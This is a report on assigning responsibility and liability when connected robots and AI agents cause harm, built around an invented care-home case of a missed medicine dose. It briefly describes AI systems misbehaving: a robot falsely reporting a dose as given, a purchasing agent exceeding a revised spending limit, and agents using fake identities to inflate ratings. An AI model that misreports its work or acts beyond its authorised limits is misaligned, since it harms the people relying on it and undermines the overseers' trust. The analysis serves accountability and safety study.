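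The scores need not add up to 1, so they cannot be used to divide compensation. They are more useful for prevention. A score of 1 marks a place where one change would have prevented the harm. Low scores mean that prevention would have taken several changes. If ten robots repeat a false report and any one of them would have convinced the nurse, each scores 1/10, and repairing only one would not have prevented the harm.

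The measure also ignores the size of a contribution. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person leaves 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another leaves 100. The porch can bear 999 pounds, so it collapses. Chockler and Halpern give each person a score of 1/2, although by their own formula both should score 1, because removing either load would have saved the porch. The scores are equal either way, but many people would hold the person who left 900 pounds more responsible.

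### Why a causal score is not blame

The nurse scores 1 in both versions of the care-home model, the same as the robot that made the false report. The measure does not include what she knew or what anyone could reasonably expect of her.

Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate *degree of blame*, the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. They imagine ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and none of the marksmen knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

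Suppose the nurse in the care home has reason to think that one report in 1,000 is false. Her reliance on a report matters only if the report is false, so her degree of blame is 1/1,000. Suppose the delivery robot's maker knows from its own tests that one report in 20 is false, and expects nobody to check the reports. Its degree of blame for letting the robot send a false report is 1/20, or 50 times the nurse's. If the maker had shared its test results with the nurse, her degree of blame would also be 1/20.

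This calculation seems to reward a maker that never runs tests. Chockler and Halpern answer that it can use what someone should have known, as in the case of a doctor who prescribes a drug without learning of its well-documented side effects. Somebody still has to decide what the doctor or the maker should have known, because the formula doesn't determine that.

The same method can handle harms that nobody can trace individually. Suppose residents missed 20 doses in every 1,000 before the home connected its robots and 30 in every 1,000 afterwards. If the connections prevented none of the misses that would have happened without them, there is a one-in-three chance that they caused any particular dose missed afterwards.

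Even the degree of blame leaves out much of what people mean by "blame". Chockler and Halpern say that a moral judgement also has to consider intentions and available alternatives. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes ways to measure after an accident whether an agent's behaviour looks intentional. That could help if a machine appears to have pursued a harmful goal, but it would help less in the care home, where nothing suggests that any machine was trying to make the resident miss her medicine.

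### When chance plays a part

Chockler and Halpern's measure treats each event as having definite consequences. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) allows for chance. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, and neither brakes. Braking would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop car 1 and a 60% chance of failing to stop car 2.

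| Cars that do not brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12% |
| Car 1 only | 60% |
| Car 2 only | 20% |
| Both | 100% |

Mu and Najib divide responsibility with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages how much each car adds to the risk across every order in which the cars could commit to not braking. Car 1 adds 48 percentage points if it commits first and 80 if it commits second, an average of 64. Car 2 adds 8 if it commits first and 40 if it commits second, an average of 24. Together they bear 88 points. The remaining 12 belong to neither, because the cars might have crashed even if both had braked.

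Car 1 bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. This principle is reasonable, but awkwardly, car 2's share would double to 48 if its maker improved its brakes to match car 1's and the car still failed to use them. The maker can avoid this by making the car brake, since a car that brakes bears no responsibility.

Applying the Shapley value to the care home gives shares that do add up to 100%:

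| Contribution | Score, one message | Shapley share, one message | Score, message and screen | Shapley share, message and screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New time does not arrive | 1 | 25% | 1 | 30% |
| Delivery robot makes a false report | 1 | 25% | 1 | 30% |
| Companion robot repeats it | 1 | 25% | 1/2 | 5% |
| Screen shows it | – | – | 1/2 | 5% |
| Nurse relies on it | 1 | 25% | 1 | 30% |

These figures assume that the nurse would have caught the error if she had checked. If she would have caught it only half the time, her share in the one-message case falls from 25% to 12.5%. Unlike 1/(k + 1), the Shapley value can therefore reflect how much power each contributor had.

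The method also requires much more information. Few investigators will know the chance that a nurse would have spotted an error, and 20 contributors can form more than a million groups, each with a risk that investigators must work out. Mu and Najib illustrate the method with small examples, not real accidents, and do not present it as an account of moral responsibility. The 30% it gives the nurse is a good reason not to treat it as one.

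### Responsibility without fault

A more radical answer is to assign responsibility without looking for fault. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) considers networks of people and machines whose separate actions are morally neutral but together cause harm. He proposes identifying the network that caused the harm and holding every member fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. Members can avoid responsibility by showing that they were not involved. The network then changes its behaviour, and the process repeats until the outcome is acceptable.

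Two Dutch Supreme Court cases show how responsibility can be assigned when no single party caused the problem alone. Dutch rules let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the court held all three cyclists in such a row responsible, including the two who had been riding legally before the third arrived, because each could easily have ended the violation. A 1931 case concerned a river where only three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth joined them, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to move.

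The care home resembles both cases. Each company could have added a check at modest cost, just as each cyclist could have dropped back. But the home made the connections, so it is also like the fourth boat. That comparison is a little unfair because the person who adds a new link may not be able to see the danger, whereas anyone can count boats.

Under this rule, people may be blamed for things they could not have prevented. Floridi accepts that this is sometimes unfair, but replies that the rule aims to prevent harm rather than to punish, and that if everyone knows it in advance, they can act to avoid the harm. That defence works for companies that can redesign their products, but it is much weaker for a nurse who cannot change the machines and may not be in a position to refuse to work with them. Floridi acknowledges that an executive can challenge a bad policy more easily than a junior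 employee can.

Some evidence also suggests that making more parties responsible does not necessarily make them more cautious. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, naming one safety lead worked better than making every coding agent responsible for safety. A company that expects to pay for harm may behave differently from a coding agent, but the result suggests that shared responsibility needs a named person to act on it.

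### Treating the group as one agent

People already hold companies responsible for things that no single employee decided. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this practice by arguing that an organised group can hold a view that most of its members reject. Suppose three managers at a robot company must decide whether nurses can stop checking doses. They agree that nurses can stop only if the robot's reports are accurate and the network is reliable.

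| | Are the reports accurate? | Is the network reliable? | Can the check go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's three managers vote on the two factual questions and the company acts on the answers, it drops the check, although two of the managers think dropping it is wrong. Blaming the company for the decision makes more sense than blaming those two, since the company chose the procedure, could weigh the evidence and controlled the product.

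Thompson objects on practical grounds that a penalty on an organisation still falls on its members, whether or not they did anything wrong. Thompson adds that if only the organisation is responsible, careless managers avoid blame just as careful ones do. Thompson would still fine organisations but also look for responsible individuals. A company can also close, as the maker of the Moxie robot did, leaving nobody to explain or repair anything.

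A more basic difficulty with linked machines is that there may be no group agent to blame. The three companies in the care home, for example, have no shared budget, spokesperson or way of making decisions. Group agency therefore works best under singular governance, where one organisation runs all the machines. It could work under federated governance if the organisations set up a body that can make decisions and pay for mistakes, but it is of very little use in an open environment.

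### Naming someone in advance

Organisations can also assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Thompson proposes giving named people the task of looking for weaknesses in how an organisation works and getting them fixed. If those people neglect the task and a disaster follows, others know whom to blame, even if many people contributed to it.

In the care home, one manager could be in charge of the links between machines. That manager would approve each new connection, ask what happens if a message is late or false, and have the power to disconnect a machine. After the missed dose, it would be enough to ask whether the manager had considered false reports and taken sensible steps to deal with them. Nobody would need to prove that the manager caused the missed dose.

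This seems the most practical of the proposals, but it has weaknesses. Thompson wants overseers to be independent and well informed, but admits that these aims conflict, because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. The care-home manager has a similar problem, because the people who understand the delivery robot best work for the company that sells it. The suppliers' contracts would have to give the manager access to test results and warning of software changes.

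The second weakness is that institutions may avoid enforcing the responsibility they have assigned. Thompson describes how the 9/11 Commission chose not to blame individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. A care home that depends on a supplier may be just as reluctant to say who was at fault.

Machines could help by asking one another to justify what they have done, as Cranefield and Oren (2026) discuss in *Designing for Accountable Agents*. The companion robot could ask the delivery robot what evidence it has that the resident took her medicine, question a weak answer, and refuse to pass on the claim. The paper sets out a research agenda rather than a tested system. Such exchanges could prevent errors, but they would not make a robot accountable to the resident's family, who can reasonably expect a person to explain what happened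 and put it right.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers think Matthias exaggerated the problem. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility takes several forms, so someone who is not responsible in one sense may still be responsible in another. The delivery robot's maker, for example, might not deserve moral condemnation but can still owe an explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who believe in such gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why they would be so bad.

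Thompson's treatment of ignorance supports the sceptics. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if mistakes of that kind were likely. The companion robot's maker could not have known that the delivery robot would send a false report that day, but it could have known that some machine would eventually send one, and designed its robot to name the source. Matthias rejects this kind of reasoning, arguing that knowing how often lifts perform well is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. But people are routinely responsible for risks they can estimate, even when they cannot predict each accident, and a company can likewise be responsible if it knows that one report in 20 is false but not which one.

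The sceptics' case is weaker when a combination of machines fails in a new way. If makers had a duty to foresee that "something might go wrong", every maker would be to blame for every accident. The sellers of the book on flies would have deserved little blame if nobody had seen two pricing programs push each other's prices up before. A seller who makes the same mistake today has less excuse, because the case is well known. The responsibility gap is real but narrower than Matthias suggests, and it shrinks as people learn about each kind of failure.

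### Blame for the nearest person

Insisting that somebody must be responsible is also risky, because the search may stop at the person closest to the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

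The nurse is an obvious person to blame. She was the last person who could have prevented the missed dose, and her failure to check is easy to describe. The lost update and the unverified message take longer to explain, and the companies that could explain them have reasons not to.

A maker can also create a crumple zone through its written instructions. Suppose the delivery robot's manual requires staff to confirm every dose in person. By Matthias's account of ordinary machines, this passes control, and therefore responsibility, to the nurse. But if she has 40 residents and each check takes two minutes, the checks take 80 minutes per medicine round. That is probably the time the robot was supposed to save, so the manual gives her a duty she cannot perform.

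Assigning responsibility by role can go wrong in the same way. The manager in charge of the links becomes a scapegoat if the home never gives them the time, information or authority to refuse a connection.

The nearest person can still be at fault. If the companion robot had told the nurse that the dose was unconfirmed and she had ignored the warning despite having time to act, she would deserve some of the blame. The home should ask what warning she had, whether she had time to act on it, and whether she had the authority to override the machines. If she had none of these, the home should put the same questions to the people who designed her job and connected the robots.

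## Identifying machines and reconstructing what they did

Before the care home can put those questions to anyone, an investigator has to find out which machine acted, for whom, on what information and in what order. If one company had made and run every machine, the investigator might find all of this in its records, but here the evidence is in three companies' logs.

### A flight recorder for social robots

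In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) call for accidents with social robots to be investigated as rigorously as air and rail accidents. They propose that every robot carry an *ethical black box*, a rugged recorder modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. In Pepper, a humanoid with 25 sensors and 20 motors, the recorder would store samples from the cameras and microphones, commands to the motors, the robot's speech and screen display, its position, battery level and network connection, and its high-level decisions. Ideally it would keep both the sound of a spoken command and the words the robot recognised, so that an investigator could tell a misheard command from a badly executed one.

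Each entry has a date and time, and new data overwrite the oldest. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's recorder may keep only 30 seconds.

Winfield and colleagues use *why-because analysis* to find causes. Investigators start from the accident and work backwards. For each suspected cause, they ask whether the next event would still have happened without it. They also include events that should have happened but did not, so the method suits linked machines, where a message can fail to arrive.

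Winfield and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented accident. Rose, who lives alone with a care robot, falls from a chair, and the robot fails to call for help. Its recorder shows that it kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, which carried data from the sensors that detect falls. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. She had forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet, which would not have helped anyway because it also sent its signal through the hub. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but did fail to raise the alarm. They recommend adding a backup connection and having the robot report lost connections to an engineer instead of to Rose.

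The recorder could not have explained everything. The robot's own sensors were also producing bad data, and the investigators learned that disinfectant was the cause only by interviewing the cleaner.

The proposed team has an independent lead investigator, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a manager from the site and an engineer from the manufacturer. In 2020 no agency existed to assemble such a team. Winfield and colleagues doubted that England's care regulator or its workplace-safety regulator had the expertise. They still planned to test the method on staged accidents with real robots, so the paper describes how an investigation could work but does not measure how often it would find the right cause.

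### Three makers with three logs

Rose's robot had one maker and one recorder, but the machines in the care home come from three makers, and each may use a different name for the same dose. Each maker would also want its own engineer on the team, and all three engineers would have a stake in the result.

The companies may also keep their logs for different periods. Suppose the scheduling agent's log goes back 30 days but the delivery robot's only 24 hours. If the family raises the missed dose two days later, the robot's record of that day has already been overwritten. The home therefore needs a way to tell all three companies at once to stop overwriting their logs.

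Even complete logs can be hard to put in order, because the machines' clocks may disagree. Suppose robot A's clock runs 200 milliseconds (ms) ahead of robot B's, and a message from A takes 50 ms to reach B. A records sending it at 0.300 seconds, when B's clock shows 0.100 seconds, so B records receiving it at 0.150 seconds. If an investigator sorted the entries by time, B would appear to have received the message 150 ms before A sent it.

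In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published a solution that replaces the time of day with a counter, known as a *logical clock*. It has three rules:

1. Each machine adds 1 to its counter at every event it records.
2. It attaches the new value to any message it sends.
3. On receiving a message, a machine sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own value and the value in the message.

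If machine A's counter is at 7 when it sends a message and machine B's is at 3, B records the receipt as event 8. The receipt of a message therefore always has a higher number than its sending, and B's later events have higher numbers still. An event that could have influenced another through a chain of messages has the lower number.

An event with a lower number did not necessarily influence one with a higher number. Event 5 on one robot may have had no effect on event 6 on another, because the two robots may never have communicated. *Vector clocks* can identify such unrelated events by keeping a separate count for every machine, but each message in a fleet of 20 then has to carry 20 numbers.

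Counters also cannot show how long anything took, which matters when checking whether information had expired. To measure durations, the investigator can estimate the gap between the clocks from the messages. A message cannot arrive before it leaves, so A's clock must be at least 150 ms ahead of B's. Suppose B then replies at 0.200 seconds by its own clock, and A records the reply at 0.450 seconds. By the same reasoning, A's clock is at most 250 ms ahead. The midpoint, 200 ms, is correct if both messages took equally long.

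### Reconstructing the missed dose

Suppose the three machines in the care home use such counters, and the scheduling agent has moved a resident's evening dose from 18:00 to 20:00. The table shows an invented log, sorted by the times the machines recorded.

| Recorded time | Machine | Counter | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:10 | Scheduling agent | 1 | Moves the dose to 20:00 |
| 17:10 | Scheduling agent | 2 | Sends the new time to the delivery robot |
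| 18:01 | Companion robot | 4 | Receives "dose given" from the delivery robot |
| 18:02 | Companion robot | 5 | Tells the nurse "dose given" |
| 18:04 | Delivery robot | 1 | Arrives at the resident's room |
| 18:04 | Delivery robot | 2 | Sensor shows that the medicine cup is empty |
| 18:05 | Delivery robot | 3 | Sends "dose given" to the companion robot |

The logs have the companion robot telling the nurse about the dose three minutes before the delivery robot reported it. But the counters show that the report left the delivery robot as event 3 and reached the companion robot as event 4, so the delivery robot's clock must be at least four minutes ahead of the companion robot's. Without the counters, the delivery robot's maker could claim that the companion robot had made the report up.

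The counters can't be used to place the schedule change before or after the robots' actions, because no message from the scheduling agent reached either robot. The agent's second entry has a higher number than the delivery robot's arrival, although it happened earlier. The ordinary clocks are good enough here, because the two entries are 54 minutes apart and nothing suggests a clock error that large.

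The delivery robot has no entry for the new time. The network may have lost the message, the robot may have failed to process it, or someone may have deleted the entry. If the robot had been required to acknowledge every schedule change, the scheduling agent would have recorded the missing reply and could have alerted staff at 17:11.

The investigator also cannot tell from the logs why the cup was empty and needs the home's medicine record, which shows that staff were following the new schedule and had not yet filled the cup. The robot treated an empty cup as proof that the resident had swallowed her pill. If the robot had received the new time, it would have come at 20:00 with a full cup. It would also have had no reason to report the dose as given if it had checked the cup before setting off. Answers like these supply the causal model that the 1/(k + 1) score depends on.

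Solozobov distinguishes evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that lets others judge whether the process was adequate. An entry reading "delivery procedure completed" would be the first kind. The sensor reading is the second kind, because it shows how weak the robot's grounds were. Neither kind can show what the nurse understood or how busy she was, so the investigator also has to ask her.

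### Tracing failures automatically

A log with seven entries is easy to read, but a team of software agents can produce one with more than 100 steps. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs could find the mistake in place of a human reader. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts marked the agent and step responsible, which took them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers.

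The experts looked for the *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there were several, they chose the earliest. The best automatic method identified the agent that made this error in 53.5% of cases, but the highest accuracy for identifying the exact step was 14.2%.

Results have since improved. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave logs from the same dataset to recent models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used the older GPT-4o but had it map how information passed between steps and then test up to four possible sources of the failure. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program on labelled failures to rank the steps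 by their wording. The table gives the best score for each measure, which sometimes came from different models.

| Study | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, short and long | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, short | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, long | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short | 66.7% | 52.4% |
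| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, long | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | Errors that researchers inserted | – | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | Natural failures | – | 27.1% |

The last two rows matter most to an investigator. The same method found nine in ten planted errors but only about a quarter of natural ones, so a supplier's success rate on planted errors is a poor guide to how well its method would work on real accidents. Planted errors may leave more recognisable traces in the text, and the program also had far more of them to learn from, 6,257 failures against 218 natural ones.

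The other scores also call for caution. The scores Zheng and colleagues report for long logs imply a test set of only 28 logs, so a single log changes the result by almost four percentage points. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can also score well by learning where in a log the labelled mistakes tend to be.

Naming the right agent is easier than finding the step where it went wrong, partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that in tests on long logs, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%. It therefore often blamed the right agent for the wrong step. This may be enough for a programmer deciding which agent to examine first, but it would be a poor basis for telling a company what its robot did wrong.

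Links between agents are part of what makes errors hard to trace. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent logs out of its tests because tracing planted errors in them is nearly a solved problem. In a team, an agent that introduces a mistake can look much like one that repeats it. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, describe a run in which one agent correctly calculated that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error went into the final answer. Their method checks whether each agent faithfully used what it received. Across five sets of logs, it correctly identified the faulty step 2 to 11 percentage points more often than the same model reading the whole log at once. A check like this could help clear the companion robot, which accurately repeated a false report.

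Better records also make failures easier to attribute. The Who&When logs contain what agents produced but not everything they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this made at least 21% of the failures in those logs impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 natural failures with complete records. An LLM found the step responsible for the failure in 30% of cases when it had the agents' inputs and the description of the system, against 17% without them. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised the figure to 33%. A care home can use this method on software such as a scheduling agent, but not on events that involved a resident, because those can't be rerun.

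Even a perfect tracer's answer would depend on what counts as the cause. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, which in the care home is the lost schedule update. Chen and colleagues choose the point at which failure became unavoidable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that agent. Applied to people, their rule would attribute the failure to the nurse if the robot's manual told her to confirm every dose, whether or not she had time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several attributions can be valid at once and that a tracer should list them all with its reasons. That seems better for accidents, since investigators can then test each one with why-because analysis. All of these results come from software agents and text logs, while tracing failures involving robots would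 also mean accounting for sensor data, physical movement and people.

### Who an agent is acting for

A log entry that contains only the name "the medication agent" is of little use if 20 copies of that agent were running. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend giving each running copy a lasting identifier, tied to a named person or organisation that is accountable for it. They describe three ways this link can be lost: several people may share the account an agent uses, one agent may serve several people without recording whose task it is doing, or the organisation may never have recorded who owns the agent.

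The investigator also needs a record of *delegated authority*, meaning who allowed the agent to do what. In the care home, this record might state that the manager has given this copy of the scheduling agent permission, until the end of the month, to move doses by up to two hours. If that agent asked another for help, it could pass on only part of its permission, and the new record would refer back to the manager's.

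Permissions can change during a task. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent whose owner cuts its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 while it is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. An investigator who saw only the original permission would think the purchase was authorised. The log therefore has to include the permission in force at each important action.

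A name on a screen does not prove who someone is or what authority they have. One case study by Shapira and colleagues concerns impersonation of an agent's owner. A *digital signature* is better evidence, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it and anyone can check it. A signature does not help if someone steals the key, as in the case of the stolen Shark vacuum certificate.

Common standards would let one company's machines check another's identifiers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Shapira and colleagues, its priorities include agent identity, authorisation and security. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues described the standards for digital credentials as mature but found no widely trusted organisation to issue credentials to agents. They compared this to a gap that Let's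 Encrypt, a free, automated service, had filled for secure websites. They thought a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise an equivalent for agents, but none had taken on the job.

### Counting the people behind Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network that only AI agents may join, the number of agents revealed little about who was behind them. Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who examined more than 1.5 million agents there and could confirm only about 17,000 human principals.

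If those people ran all the agents, each ran about 88 on average. If they ran only some, nobody could tell who ran the rest. Reid and colleagues treat the figures as some evidence of fabricated identities, but a person can have honest reasons to run many agents, so the figures alone do not prove deception.

One hundred agents agreeing on Moltbook could represent one person's opinion. Creating many identities to gain influence is called a *Sybil attack*. For example, a delivery service's agent could register extra accounts and use them to praise its own reliability. A care home that chose the service by its ratings from other agents would then be relying on the service's opinion of itself. The rating system could discount such praise if each account were linked to a verified principal. It wouldn't have to publish the principal's name, as long as it could tell which accounts shared a principal.

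### Attribution in each governance tier

Reid and colleagues separate finding the agent that caused an outcome from finding the principal who authorised it. Finding the agent can fail because the record is incomplete, or because the decisive step is hard to identify even in a complete record. It can also fail because no single step was decisive, in which case, they say, only the participating agents as a group can be the cause.

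They think better record-keeping would solve the first two. This seems too optimistic about the second, because tracers with complete records still missed the right step about 70% of the time.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation can log every action and message, identify each running copy and name an owner for it. It can also decide in advance who answers for each part of the system. Reid and colleagues consider the missing links between agents and principals a solvable problem in this setting, because suitable technology already exists.

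With **federated governance**, each organisation's log covers only its own systems. The common rules therefore have to provide for shared identifiers and a log that reveals tampering, and each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions. The signature makes it hard for the organisation to change its account later, though it does not prove that an action took place. In the care home, such rules would have let the investigator join the three logs without fully trusting any of the makers.

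In open environments, no one can require every agent to have an identity. A commercial platform can issue identifiers to its own agents, but an agent run on a private computer has no such issuer. Such an agent can break an agreement and return under another name. An organisation can still give its own agents credentials that others can check, refuse important transactions with agents that have none, and share reports of incidents. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central service to announce the change, so current systems let credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

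### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Continuous recording is harder to justify in a bedroom than in a cockpit. Pepper has four microphones and two cameras, so a recorder that stored all their output would capture residents undressing, visitors talking and staff at work. Combining several machines' logs reveals even more, such as when a resident takes her medicine, who visits her and how she seemed that day.

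Much of this recording is unnecessary for investigating problems that arise from links between machines. If a robot makes 10,000 entries a day about its messages and decisions, at 500 bytes each, they take up 5 megabytes. Two video streams at one megabit per second each would add about 21.6 gigabytes a day, more than 4,000 times as much. The home could keep messages and decisions for months and overwrite video within a day unless someone reports an incident. It would sometimes lose useful evidence, such as footage of a pill rolling under the bed, but residents would have far more privacy.

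Messages can also contain medical details, so the companies should keep their logs separate until there is something to investigate. The investigator can then start from the harm, follow the messages backwards and request only the entries along that chain. In the invented case, the investigator would request seven entries and the medicine record. This method can miss a cause that left no message, in which case the investigator would have to justify a wider search.

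Logging every decision in equal detail would waste effort and storage. Solozobov describes a scheme with brief records for some decisions, fuller ones for a sample and complete ones where necessary. A delivery robot could keep complete records of every dose report and brief ones of its corridor trips. But Cranefield and Oren note that an agent may have to decide what to preserve before anyone asks it for an account. A corridor trip may later matter if the robot blocked a nurse hurrying to an emergency.

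Makers may also resist disclosure because detailed logs can reveal how their products work. They could often hand over the messages and sensor readings without the underlying software. If the dispute is about why the robot treated an empty cup as proof, an independent expert could inspect the software under a confidentiality agreement. Each maker could also give the home a daily *hash* of its log, a short code calculated from the contents. If the maker later changed an entry, the code would no longer match, and the home could check this without having seen the log beforehand. A matching code would not show that the original entries were true or complete.

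Fear of blame is another reason to record less. Aviation addresses this by separating safety investigations from efforts to punish people or win lawsuits. Winfield and colleagues explain that this encourages staff to speak openly, and they want robot makers to share accident data with similar openness. But a family that wants to know who failed their mother may not accept an inquiry that doesn't assign blame. The home could run a safety investigation and a separate accountability review, using the same machine logs for both but keeping what staff said in confidence out of the accountability review.

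## Legal liability for connected robots and agents

To be compensated, the resident would need a legal claim, and usually an injury, because neither the safety investigation nor the accountability review would pay her anything. If she had taken her pill an hour late and stayed well, she would have little to claim for. Suppose instead that the pill was a blood thinner, she had a stroke that night, and her treatment and other losses came to €90,000.

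### Four routes to compensation

The details differ between countries, but an injured person can generally choose among four kinds of claim, or combine them.

| Route | Whom the resident can sue | What she must prove | What linked machines make harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone who owed her a duty of care | Carelessness that caused her injury | Finding the careless party when each followed its own procedures |
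| Product liability | Makers, and sometimes importers or sellers | A defect that caused her injury, but not carelessness | Finding the defective product when several failed in combination |
| Contract | Whoever made her a promise, in this case the home | A broken promise that caused her loss | She has no contract with the makers |
| Responsibility for an agent's acts | The person or company the agent acted for | That the agent did wrong while acting for them | Several companies may have a say in what one machine does |

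The home is normally liable for a nurse's carelessness because it employs her. A machine cannot be an employee because the law does not treat it as a person. But courts have held companies responsible for what their software tells people. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes two such rulings. Air Canada refused to honour a discount its chatbot had promised, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal sided with the passenger. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

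Both rulings concern a company's own system, so neither decides who is liable when one company's robot repeats another company's false message. Schneier also argues that the law should treat every AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. This proposal leaves open who "deploys" a robot that a household uses but the maker controls from a server.

Whichever route the resident chooses, she has to show that the missed dose caused the stroke. If missing a dose multiplies the risk of a stroke that night by R, and never prevents one, the chance that it caused this stroke is 1 − 1/R. If the risk doubles, that chance is exactly 50%, which is not quite enough where a court requires "more likely than not". This part of the case depends on medical evidence rather than the machines' logs.

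### What counts as a defect under the new EU directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that makers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 December, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older robots stay under the 1985 rules, but a software update that substantially changes one can make it a new product in law, so one fleet may fall under both sets of rules.

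Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and the company that develops an AI system is a manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any business activity, but a robot maker that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software.

Information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The companion robot's maker might argue that "dose given" was likewise only information. That argument looks weak, because the resident would be complaining about how the robot handles reports, which is a matter of design.

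A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it, including through a connection. The directive and its explanatory recitals cover many of the failures that links can cause:

| Problem | How the directive treats it |
|---|---|
| The connection drops | The robot may be defective if it becomes unsafe without a connection; its maker does not answer for the internet provider's failings |
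| A robot learns harmful behaviour | The maker remains liable for a design that allows it |
| A hacker exploits a security flaw | The flaw can be a defect, and the hacker's part does not reduce the maker's liability |
| The manual tells staff to check everything | A warning alone cannot make an unsafe product safe |
| The same fault runs through a fleet | A court can find one robot defective because others from the same production series were |

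The rule in the fourth row protects the nurse as well as the resident, because a maker cannot escape liability by assigning her checks that she has no time to perform. The rule in the second row narrows the responsibility gap that Matthias described, at least for compensation. Under this rule, the maker of his galloping robot pet would probably have to pay for the child's injuries.

The word "foreseeable" leaves some harms uncovered. Products can each be as safe as people can expect, including when used with other products their makers should have foreseen, and still injure someone when combined in an unforeseeable way. In that case no product is defective, so no maker has to pay under the directive.

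### Who made the connection

A maker can also be liable for a defect in someone else's product if that product is a *component* of the maker's own product. The directive defines components to include software and digital services that are merely connected to a product. The maker is liable for defects in them if it made the connection, or authorised or consented to it.

If the delivery robot's maker sells a connector for the scheduling agent and advertises the two as a pair, it has consented to the connection and is liable for harm from a defect in either. If the home's own technician links them through an open interface, the maker has not consented. Making a connection possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others does not count as consent. The maker is then liable only for defects in its own robot, although the robot may still be defective if it works badly with a system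 it could foreseeably be connected to.

This rule is sensible because a maker can test the connections it endorses. But it also gives makers a reason to endorse as few as possible, which would leave customers to make untested connections themselves.

The home could even become a manufacturer in law. Someone outside the maker's control can become one by changing a product's purpose in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, making the product more dangerous, and then putting it into service. Using a companion robot built for conversation to confirm medicine doses might qualify. Courts have yet to decide whether adding a data link is enough on its own.

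### Evidence and presumptions

The resident still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Under the directive, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form she can understand. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.

The court must also presume that a product was defective if any of these conditions holds:

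- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm in normal use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

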